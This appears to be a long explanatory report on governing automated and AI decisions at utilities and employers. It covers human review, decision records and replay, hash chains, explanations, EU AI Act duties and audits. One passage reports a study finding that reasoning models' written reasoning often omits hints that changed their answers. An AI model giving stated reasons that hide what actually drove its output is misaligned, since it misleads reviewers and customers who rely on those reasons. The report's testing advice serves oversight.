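| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible | Postponed in 2025 from 1 February to 30 June 2026 |

Colorado's legislators postponed their act to allow time to revise it, so the 2024 text may not reflect what employers there must now do.

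California's privacy regulations don't treat software as replacing human decision-making if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The Amsterdam court looked for similar human involvement at Uber. The regulations cover larger for-profit businesses, so they apply to an investor-owned electricity company but not a city-owned one.

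None of these laws gives American workers a general right to a fair hearing before dismissal. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful. Union contracts, which are common in utilities, often require just cause for dismissal and let an arbitrator review the evidence, so they matter more to many line workers than any law on AI.

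### Rosters and fatigue

A company that uses software to schedule crews repairing high-voltage lines has to treat it as part of its safety equipment, because a bad roster can kill someone as well as making the crew tired and unhappy, as it would call-centre staff.

Suppose a line worker finishes at 5 p.m. on Monday, goes out to an emergency from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m., and has a shift at 7:30 on Tuesday morning. If the scheduling software counts only planned shifts, it will record 14.5 hours of rest before Tuesday's shift, though he has had only 4.5 hours since the emergency. A dispatcher who reviews the roster using the same data will see nothing wrong. The software should count the hours actually worked and apply a fixed minimum rest period that it can't shorten to fill a shift. EU law normally entitles workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, though countries may let electricity,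 gas and water companies depart from this if they provide equivalent rest later.

Some companies may want to use AI to estimate fatigue from working hours, driving or camera footage. Suppose 200 people are on storm duty and 10 are dangerously tired. The software flags eight of them, along with 19 who are fine. Sending all 27 home would slow the repairs, but letting a busy supervisor dismiss the flags would be worse, since tired people often insist that they can carry on. It would be sensible to take flagged workers off dangerous work at once and let only a trained supervisor who has spoken to them put them back. The two tired workers the software missed must also be able to stop, without having to disprove their good scores.

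The company should keep safety decisions separate from decisions about pay and discipline. If a high fatigue score leads to lost overtime or a warning, workers will learn to hide their tiredness and the score will become less accurate. The company should pay workers for any shift it takes them off, and keep single scores out of their disciplinary records.

Such scores are also intrusive. The Platform Work Directive bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer their health. It is unclear whether tiredness would count. A utility outside the directive could avoid much of the intrusion by relying on hours worked, which it already has to record and workers can easily check.

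### Cost, consistency and human bias

Employers object that review is expensive, which is a good reason not to read every application but a weak reason not to review dismissals. Spending a full day on each of 40 cases would cost the company in the example £13,440 a year, which is small next to the wages of 3,000 people.

The objection about consistency is stronger. One supervisor may forgive three late arrivals and another may issue a warning for them, but software applies the same threshold to both employees. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that "the human in the loop" is often many people, each responsible for a different region or group, and that their separate decisions can defeat the organisation's overall aim.

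By showing reviewers how similar past cases ended and asking them to explain any decision that differs, a company can reduce this problem without removing the reviewers. Some differences will be justified, as when one employee was late because of a sick child and another overslept.

People discriminated in recruitment long before AI. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Bias can also return during review, as it did in the European Commission's experiment.

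Replacing recruiters with software doesn't remove their bias if the software learned from their past choices. But software is easier to test than recruiters are. A company can change only the names on 5,000 real applications and run them again in minutes, though this won't detect bias that enters through other details, such as a career break to raise children. The company can also compare the shortlist before and after recruiters change it. If the software shortlists 20% of men and 19% of women, and the final figures are 20% and 15%, the recruiters are widening the gap.

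## Records that let a decision be reconstructed and explained

A good record of each decision would have given Uber the evidence it lacked in the Amsterdam case. Such records also help a company correct its mistakes, because staff who can reconstruct a wrong decision can find out what caused it and who else it affected.

### One complete record

The table shows a full record for an invented disconnection, with the reason for keeping each part.

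| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data as they stood | 3 November, 06:00: £412 overdue; no payment for four months; reading of 4,812 typed in on 30 June while the meter was offline; no medical note | Later corrections would hide what the model received |
| Model and version | Arrears model 3.2 | Engineers can run the same software again |
| Settings | Predicts non-payment within 60 days; for a language model, the prompt goes here | One model can give different results under different settings |
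| Output | 0.86 | This is what the reviewer was checking |
| Threshold | 0.80, approved by the head of credit on 1 September | It identifies who chose the cut-off |
| Reviewer | Employee 2217, who may cancel a disconnection | A reviewer without authority isn't a safeguard |
| What the reviewer saw | Score, balance and payment history; call notes one click away, not opened | It separates careless review from a bad screen |
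| Time spent | Opened 10:14:05, decided 10:20:17 | Six seconds would suggest a rubber stamp |
| Decision and reason | Approved: "Four months unpaid. Phoned twice, no answer." | Somebody can check the reason against the phone system |
| Notice | Letter on 4 November explaining how to appeal; copy attached | The customer may say it never came |
| Action | 9 November, 13:02: meter confirmed supply off | A command is not proof that the meter obeyed |
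| Appeal | Customer phoned at 15:40; employee 3051 corrected the reading to 4,182; supply back at 17:05 | The outcome shows that the decision was wrong |

Suppose the company hadn't kept the data as they stood when the decision was made. The account now contains the corrected reading and a debt of £223. An investigator who runs the model on it gets a score of 0.78, which is below the threshold. The investigator can't tell whether the model malfunctioned, somebody ignored the threshold, or the data have since changed.

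Suppose the record includes the data but not what the reviewing clerk saw. The call notes contain a complaint about the August bill, but the company can't tell whether the clerk chose not to open the notes or the screen didn't offer them. If the clerk chose not to open them, training would help. If the screen didn't offer them, every clerk is missing the same complaints and the company has to change the screen.

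Ordinary software logs tend to omit how people oversaw a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that an organisational chart is not enough to prove oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they can turn to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

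### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, an engineer runs the stored version of the model with the original data and settings, then compares the result with the recorded output. If model 3.2 returns 0.86 again, the record is consistent. The engineer can then replace the wrong reading with the right one, get 0.78, and conclude that the typing error pushed this customer over the threshold.

To reconstruct a decision, the company must keep both the model and the code that prepared its data, because a newer version of the code might count months without payment differently. Engineers should also store the unrounded score, since 0.796 appears as 0.80 on a screen but falls below a threshold of 0.80.

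A version number is useful only if it always refers to the same thing. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and for each run of the process that builds a model, so that engineers can trace a bad output to the data behind it. Ofgem advises energy companies to keep versions of their training datasets and record the weaknesses and assumptions in each.

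### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Language models are harder to replay. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the model scores every token in its vocabulary, then software converts the scores into probabilities and may pick a token partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula, so an engineer can repeat them by fixing the formula's starting point, called the seed. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text.

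A fixed seed and a temperature of zero may not be enough to reproduce a model's output, though many users assume they are. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a large study in which they weren't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that commercial services vary at temperature zero. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the lab, an AI company, attributes this mainly to how busy the servers are. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The order can change the total because computers round. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest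 of the text may then differ too.

According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, one large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. After the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this kind of change slows the model by about 34% on average with LMSYS's software, compared with 61.5% for the lab's version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that achieving exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem.

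A utility that runs its own model can replay a decision exactly, though this takes extra computing time. One that uses a supplier's online service usually can't, because it doesn't control the servers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it.

The safe course is to store the model's full input and output. Suppose a model summarises a customer's call notes before a disconnection and leaves out that she uses oxygen at night. The company should keep the instructions, the notes, the summary, the model's name and version, the settings and the time. An engineer who later runs the same notes 100 times might find that seven summaries omit the oxygen. That would show that the model is prone to the mistake, but the company would still need the stored summary to show that the model made it in this customer's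 case.

### What an agent's record needs

An agent's final message to a customer shows little about how the agent reached its decision. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the model produces an output, software turns that output into an action, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. A small difference in wording early on can lead to a different action later, so the record has to cover every round of the loop.

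Suppose another customer has paid a bill containing the same typing mistake and sends a photograph of the meter. An agent's log might look like this.

| Time | Tool call | Permission used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read the account | View accounts | Reading of 4,812, entered by hand |
| 10:02:15 | Read the photograph | View attachments | 4,182 |
| 10:02:19 | Refund £189 | Refunds up to £100 | Blocked |
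| 10:02:20 | Ask for approval of £189 | Contact a supervisor | Employee 3051 viewed both readings and approved at 10:09:42 |
| 10:09:43 | Refund £189 | One refund of £189 | Paid |

The log should include the blocked call even though no money moved. If the agent often tries to exceed its limit, its instructions may be faulty, and a log of only successful actions would not show those attempts. The agent also needs its own login, because if it works through a clerk's account, the log will record its refunds as the clerk's.

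Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed can't keep a database or a web page unchanged. By the time someone investigates, the account contains the corrected reading, so an agent repeating the task with live data would find nothing to refund. A replay has to give the agent the results it received the first time, which is why the log keeps them. The replay should run in a test system, or the agent might refund the customer twice.

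### Detecting changes to a record

After a wrong disconnection, somebody may be tempted to improve the record. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short code, and a small change to the record gives a different code. In a chain, each code also depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, record(i) is the i-th record and h(i) is its hash. In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each record becomes one number r, h(0) = 0, and each later hash is the last three digits of 37r + 11h, where h is the previous hash.

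| Record | r | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score of 0.86 | 86 | 37 × 86 + 11 × 0 = 3,182 | 182 |
| 2. Review lasted 6 seconds | 6 | 37 × 6 + 11 × 182 = 2,224 | 224 |
| 3. Supply off at 13:00 | 13 | 37 × 13 + 11 × 224 = 2,945 | 945 |

A manager later changes the review time from 6 seconds to 372. The second hash should now be 766, but the log has 224, so anybody who repeats the calculation will notice. The manager could also recalculate the second and third hashes, which would make the chain end in 907 and look consistent. To catch this, the company has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control. If an outside auditor received 945 on the evening of the disconnection, they can see that 907 doesn't match and that the log was changed.

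Two records with the same hash are easy to find with the toy function, since a review of 1,006 seconds also gives 224. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find such a pair.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was made. If a clerk wrote "phoned twice" without phoning, the chain preserves the false statement. The chain also can't show that the log is complete, because a disconnection that the software never recorded leaves no gap. The company can look for both problems by comparing the log with independent sources. The phone system should list the two calls, and if smart meters report 600 disconnections but the log contains 597, three are missing.

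### Explaining a score

A replay tells an engineer that the model gives 0.86 for this customer. It doesn't tell the customer why. Suppose the arrears model is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −1.4 + 0.5m + 0.003b

where m is the number of months without a payment and b is the overdue balance in pounds. With m = 4 and b = 412, z is 1.836 and the score is 0.86.

One kind of explanation describes which factors moved the score, and it needs a point of comparison. For example, a customer who is two months and £200 behind has a z of 0.2 and a score of 0.55. For a customer who is four months and £412 behind, the two extra months add 1.0 to z and the extra £212 adds 0.636, so the months mattered more. For complicated models, software can only estimate these contributions. Different methods may give different answers, especially when two factors tend to rise together, as debt and months without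 payment do.

Another kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result. This customer's score would have been below 0.80 if she had owed less than about £262, or had gone three months without paying instead of four. She can understand this without mathematics and see what to dispute.

Neither explanation reveals the typing error. To find it, the customer needs to see the recorded reading of 4,812, which she can compare with her meter. A company that explains its model well but doesn't show people their own data will leave many of its mistakes uncorrected.

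### When a model's stated reasons are not the real ones

A language model can also easily write an explanation of its own answer. That explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the answer, although it usually sounds sensible.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The experiment still shows that a fluent, relevant explanation can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

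Suppose a utility's model recommends disconnecting a customer, and its output lists "repeated missed payments" as the reason. Staff can test whether the customer's neighbourhood also affected the recommendation by changing only the postcode. They need to run each version many times because the output varies between runs. If the model recommends disconnection in 41 of 50 runs with the real postcode and 22 of 50 with another, the postcode affects the recommendation, even though the stated reason doesn't mention it.

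The company should store the model's stated reasons, since a reviewer may have relied on them, but label them as model output. It shouldn't send them to the customer as the explanation for a decision without a test like this. Clerks can misreport their reasons too, so the company should likewise compare what they wrote with what they opened and whom they called.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

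*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems may include a model that scores customers' ability to pay. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The provider of a disconnection model has to work out which events are relevant.

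The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal's *Article 19*). The deployer has the same duty for logs under its control, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them, and tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A sensible deployer will keep copies of these notices with its other records.

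These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's human oversight rules, which is December 2027 for a stand-alone scoring model. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, a system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private utility could therefore install a scoring model before December 2027, leave its design alone and not have to keep any of these logs. Relying on this would be unwise, because data protection law and customers' claims don't depend on when the model was installed.

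### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the right excludes systems under point 2 of the annex, which covers critical infrastructure. Someone who loses water because a safety system closed a valve therefore can't use Article 86 to get an explanation.

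The right under Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc, a research programme, interprets this to mean that the GDPR comes first. The GDPR's right covers decisions made entirely by automation, so Article 86 should matter most when a person takes a real part in the decision. If a clerk studies a credit score and then refuses a contract, the customer may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 but not under the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

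It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amending regulation postpones the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that the right applies to no system before December 2027.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The GDPR's right to an explanation is already in force, and the leading ruling on it is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but claimed the rest was a trade secret.

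An Austrian court held that this was not enough. When she tried to enforce the decision, another court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, although the assessment used by the phone company had led to a refusal. That court asked the EU's judges what the agency had to disclose.

The judges ruled that a person may demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, as in the £262 balance example. They treated the right to check one's own data as a separate right, so a customer can ask for both. If the agency had made a different assessment for the phone company, it had to give the woman that assessment and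 explain how it had reached it.

The words "actually applied" matter for records because a company that stores only its current model can explain how it would treat the customer today, which may differ from how it treated her in November.

The Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse all explanation by claiming trade secrecy, and that an Austrian provision generally allowing this was incompatible with the GDPR. The company must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. This is a reasonable compromise, though it will be slow for someone who needs a phone or an electricity contract now. The ruling binds EU countries, while British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

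### How long to keep records

A detailed record helps an investigator, but it also contains information about a person's debts, illnesses and habits. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for planning how long to keep data.

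Six months will often be too short a time to keep records. A customer disconnected in January may not find out until September that the meter reading was wrong, and in England people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. Keeping everything for six years would be excessive, so the company might keep call recordings and screen histories for a year, or until any dispute ends, and keep the data used, the score, the threshold, the reviewer's reason and the notices for six years. It can often store less detail from the start. For example, "depends on powered medical equipment" is enough to explain why a clerk stopped a disconnection, without recording the diagnosis.

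Reviewers' privacy matters too. A log of every screen they open tracks their work closely, so the company should use it to check decisions, not to rank reviewers by speed.

Hash chains complicate deletion, because removing a record makes its hash impossible to check. Engineers can keep the personal data and a long random number outside the chain, and put only a hash of the two combined into the chained record. If they later delete the data and the random number, the chain still works and nobody can recover the data by guessing. Deletion is harder when old records are reused to train a new model. Ofgem warns that no practical and robust way of removing data from a trained AI is available, so before training begins, a company should decide what data it may need to delete.

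### Getting records from a supplier

When a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the utility may hold only the score. The AI Act requires the utility, as deployer, to keep only the logs under its control. The supplier must also keep logs, but could delete them after six months if that period suits the system's purpose. If a customer complains in the eighth month, there might be no record at either company, even though neither has broken the Act.

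The utility has to close this gap in the contract. Ofgem takes the view that a company can't outsource responsibility for safety, security or fairness. Its suggested measures for suppliers include auditable training, testing, incident reporting and records of where data came from, but don't specifically mention access to the logs of individual decisions. A useful contract would require the supplier to:

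- send the utility a log of every decision each day, in a format its staff can read;
- identify the exact version of the model, and give notice before changing it;
- keep old versions available for replay for as long as customers can bring claims;
- provide the main factors behind a score, and what would have changed it, within a few days of a request;
- give confidential details to an authority or court that asks for them;
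- hand over the remaining records when the contract ends, even if the supplier is insolvent.

Receiving a daily copy of the supplier's records is much safer for a utility than having a right to request them, because a supplier in a dispute has reasons to be slow and a bankrupt one may not answer. Large AI companies may refuse to negotiate, particularly over old model versions. In that case, the utility can record its own requests to the system and the answers it receives. This gives an investigator most of what they need to examine a single decision, but not the ability to rerun it. If the supplier won't provide even the main factors behind a score, the utility shouldn't use that score to decide who has electricity.

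Before signing a contract, the utility can ask the supplier for the complete record of one trial decision. If the supplier needs three weeks and two engineers to assemble it, the utility can expect longer delays when 600 customers complain at once.

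## Audits by companies, outside auditors and utility regulators

A record of a wrong disconnection is useful only if someone reads it. In an audit, people who didn't make the decisions compare them with stated requirements, such as a law, a licence or the company's own policy. Human review examines one decision at a time and can often still change it. An audit usually comes later and covers thousands of decisions, so it can reveal a recurring fault that looks like a one-off error in any single case.

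### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor examines the 100,000 disconnections that a large electricity company carried out last year.

1. The company lists the systems that make or influence its decisions, with the purpose, owner and supplier of each.
2. The auditor sets the scope. Here it covers the arrears model, the staff who review its proposals and the remote switch. The requirements are the company's licence and its rule that a named employee must confirm that nobody in the home depends on medical equipment.
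3. The company gives the auditor access to the logs, the call recordings, a working copy of the model and the staff.
4. The auditor draws a sample from the full list of disconnections.
5. The auditor tests each case, for instance by rerunning the model on the stored data and listening to the calls.
6. The auditor reports how many cases failed, how serious the failures were and what caused them.
7. The company corrects the cause and looks for other customers with the same problem. The auditor then tests new cases to see whether the correction worked.

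Many organisations would struggle with the first step, listing the AI they use. When New York's state comptroller audited how state agencies govern AI, he found "no inventory of what AI the state is using", as quoted by Public Personnel Law (2025), a legal blog. Employees may also use tools that nobody approved. Ofgem calls this "shadow AI" in its glossary. An auditor can look for such tools by comparing the inventory with the company's software invoices and network traffic.

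An inventory limited to AI would also leave out systems such as Origin Energy's unlawful payment plan software, which followed fixed rules. It is safer to list every automated decision and note which ones involve AI.

Testing covers both the design of a safeguard and its use. The rule about medical equipment may be well designed, but the company isn't following it if the named employee confirmed the facts in only 47 of 50 cases. Staff may also perfectly follow a procedure that is badly designed because it never required them to ask about medical equipment.

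The last step, correcting the problems an audit finds, is easy to neglect. An internal audit at British Gas found inappropriate prepayment meter installations in 2021, but the company continued to install meters without consent until 2023. Each finding needs a person responsible for correcting it, a deadline and a new test.

### How many cases to check

If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

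(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases without an error. At ten minutes a case and £48 an hour, that takes 500 hours and costs £24,000.

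A single error raises the number considerably.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

The auditor should fix the sample size in advance. An auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will sometimes pass a system that should fail.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, finding no errors in 3,000 cases shows only that the error rate is below 0.125%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,750 cases.

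The sample must also be random and cover the whole period. If a data feed failed for one week in March, a sample from June won't reveal it. Auditors can learn very little about the rest of the files from a sample the company picked as typical.

A small company can check fewer cases because the sample covers much of the total. If a water company made 5,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.1% would mean five were wrong. A random sample of about 2,250 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those five, so if it contains no errors, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

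### Rare errors that do severe harm

A random sample is a poor way to find rare errors, however serious they are. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 disconnections were at homes with registered medical equipment, such as ventilators, and the company disconnected 10 of those homes wrongly. Those 10 errors are only 0.01% of all disconnections. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about six of the 200 homes, and there is a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that it would include none of the 10 errors. The auditor could spend 500 hours reviewing the sample, find no errors and correctly report an error rate below 0.1%.

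Checking all 200 homes would take about 33 hours and could find all 10 errors. The auditor therefore needs a targeted sample as well as a random one. The targeted sample should also include cases with signs of trouble, such as disconnections that the company reversed within a day, approvals that took less than ten seconds, and calls in which someone mentioned an illness. These cases can help the auditor find homes that should have been on the medical register but weren't.

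The two samples need separate treatment in the results. Suppose the auditor finds 10 errors in 1,000 random cases from the other 99,800 disconnections, and 10 errors among the 200 medical ones. Adding them together gives 20 errors in 1,200 cases, or 1.7%, which is too high because the medical cases are heavily overrepresented. Weighting each group by its size gives

(99,800 × 1% + 200 × 5%) / 100,000 ≈ 1.0%

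Both the 1.0% and the 5% belong in the report, because a manager who saw only the overall rate wouldn't know that medical homes fared five times worse than others.

Some severe errors haven't happened yet, so no sample of past cases contains them. The auditor can look for them by running invented cases through a test system. For example, an invented customer might have two accounts at one address, with a ventilator recorded on one and a debt on the other.

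### Who carries out the audit

A company can use its own auditors or commission outside ones, and a regulator can also investigate for itself.

| | Internal audit | Commissioned audit | Regulator-led audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The board or its audit committee | Usually the company, in the contract | The regulator |
| Access | Broad inside the company, but often poor at suppliers | Whatever the contract allows | Legal powers to demand information, though a company can be slow to comply |
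| Independence | The auditors are employees | The auditors are outsiders, but the company pays them and may hire them again | The company can't replace the regulator |
| Who sees the result | Managers and the board | Often only the company | The regulator, and sometimes the public |

The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, describes their work in *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input* as independent and objective assurance for boards and senior management. Internal auditors can be independent of the managers they audit if they report to the board rather than to, say, the head of debt collection, but they can't be independent of the company itself. If the board doesn't want to know how many customers the company has wrongly cut off, internal auditors have little power to make it investigate.

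Outside auditors are more independent, but the company can weaken the audit by limiting its scope. For example, it might commission an audit of the arrears model but not of the staff who approve the model's proposals. The result could be accurate and still mislead customers, so a company that publishes an audit result should also publish the audit's scope.

Regulators have the strongest powers. In competition cases, Ofgem can search premises without warning and order people to hand over documents. But a regulator supervises many companies and has few people who can test a model. It can reduce the work by rechecking a sample of the cases that a company's auditor has already checked. Suppose the auditor has passed 3,000 cases. If the regulator rechecks 100 of them and finds four errors, the auditor probably missed more than 100 across all 3,000, and the regulator has good reason to check the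 rest itself.

### New York City's hiring audits

The best-studied compulsory audit of automated decisions is the one required by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that they use the software. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the software and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier, though the employer may pay for the audit.

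The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If the software selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them.

American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking that law, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

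The ratio of one group's selection rate to another's is unreliable for small groups. If a utility's software selects 20 of 40 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting two more women would raise it to 1.0. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software chooses good candidates. Software that selected people at random would have a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group.

When software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can conceal a difference among the highest scorers. Suppose half of 2,500 men and half of 2,500 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If recruiters read only the top 200 applications, and 150 of those are from men, the selection rates are 6% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

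Few employers have published audits. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

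For *Auditing Work*, another 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law did not define clearly enough which software it covers or who counts as an independent auditor, so auditors, suppliers and employers had to interpret much of it themselves.

The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three quarters of the staff's test calls about the law to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department.

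Relying on complaints was always likely to fail because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. An audit duty for tariff software would have the same weakness. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to report every automated system they use, then deciding for itself which ones need an audit.

### New York's and Connecticut's utility regulators

New York State's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year. They must explain how they use it and what kind of model each system contains, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. According to The News International, the first reports were due in 60 days, or mid-November. Rory Christian, the commission's chairman, said some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. The commission's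 concerns include privacy and the possibility that models generate false information. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide the required inventory of its AI.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes the state's review of AI use by gas, water and electricity companies as an audit, but so far it is mostly the first step of one. A utility can report that it uses machine learning to inspect power poles without anyone outside the company testing how many cracked poles the system misses.

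The reports could still be very useful, because the commission can compare utilities and see whether several depend on the same supplier. It can also track changes over time. If a utility describes a disconnection model as advisory in one report and automatic in the next, the commission can ask who approved the change and what evidence they had. Much depends on how utilities classify their software, as it did for employers under Local Law 144.

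On 13 October, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) for a broader inquiry. They want PURA to make utilities disclose every AI system they use, along with each system's objectives, level of human oversight and governing policies. The inquiry would cover eight areas, including storm response, customer systems, smart meters and outside suppliers, according to Greenwich Free Press. The petitioners also want PURA to examine data breaches and the companies' protections against them, whether or not AI is involved.

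They based the request partly on public statements about AI by two utility groups, Avangrid and Eversource, according to Law360's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*. Tong mainly argued that everyone knows the utilities use AI, but the state doesn't know exactly where, why or with what safeguards. The petition's examples of failed AI forecasts are weak, but the case for an inventory doesn't depend on them.

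When asked about human oversight, a company could truthfully answer "human in the loop" even if a clerk has only six seconds to review each case. PURA would learn more by asking how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, how often reviewers override the software, and what share of errors planted to test them they catch.

In March 2026, Arizona Corporation Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a formal inquiry into utilities' possible use of AI and asked electricity, gas and larger water companies to take part (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). The commissioner stressed the benefits of AI and the commission's need to know how utilities use it.

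### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem has gone further than these American regulators in describing how companies should govern AI, but it hasn't required them to report every system. In its May 2026 guidance, Ofgem asks companies to keep records of the basis of AI decisions, let users escalate doubtful ones and remain responsible for systems they buy. Where necessary, the records should be detailed enough for others to review the inputs and check the processing. Ofgem treats human oversight from the earliest stage as a way to control risk, and tells companies to watch for both too much and too little trust in the AI.

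Ofgem also recommends regular review and internal audit within AI projects, and wants companies to have a monitoring and auditing plan before they adopt a system. It says boards should receive audit results along with measures of the AI's performance.

On its web page *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, Ofgem describes its AI guidance as "good practice guidance, which we encourage the sector to adopt". It considers the existing rules adequate for AI, and the guidance adds no new ones. A supplier that keeps poor records of its AI decisions therefore hasn't necessarily broken a rule.

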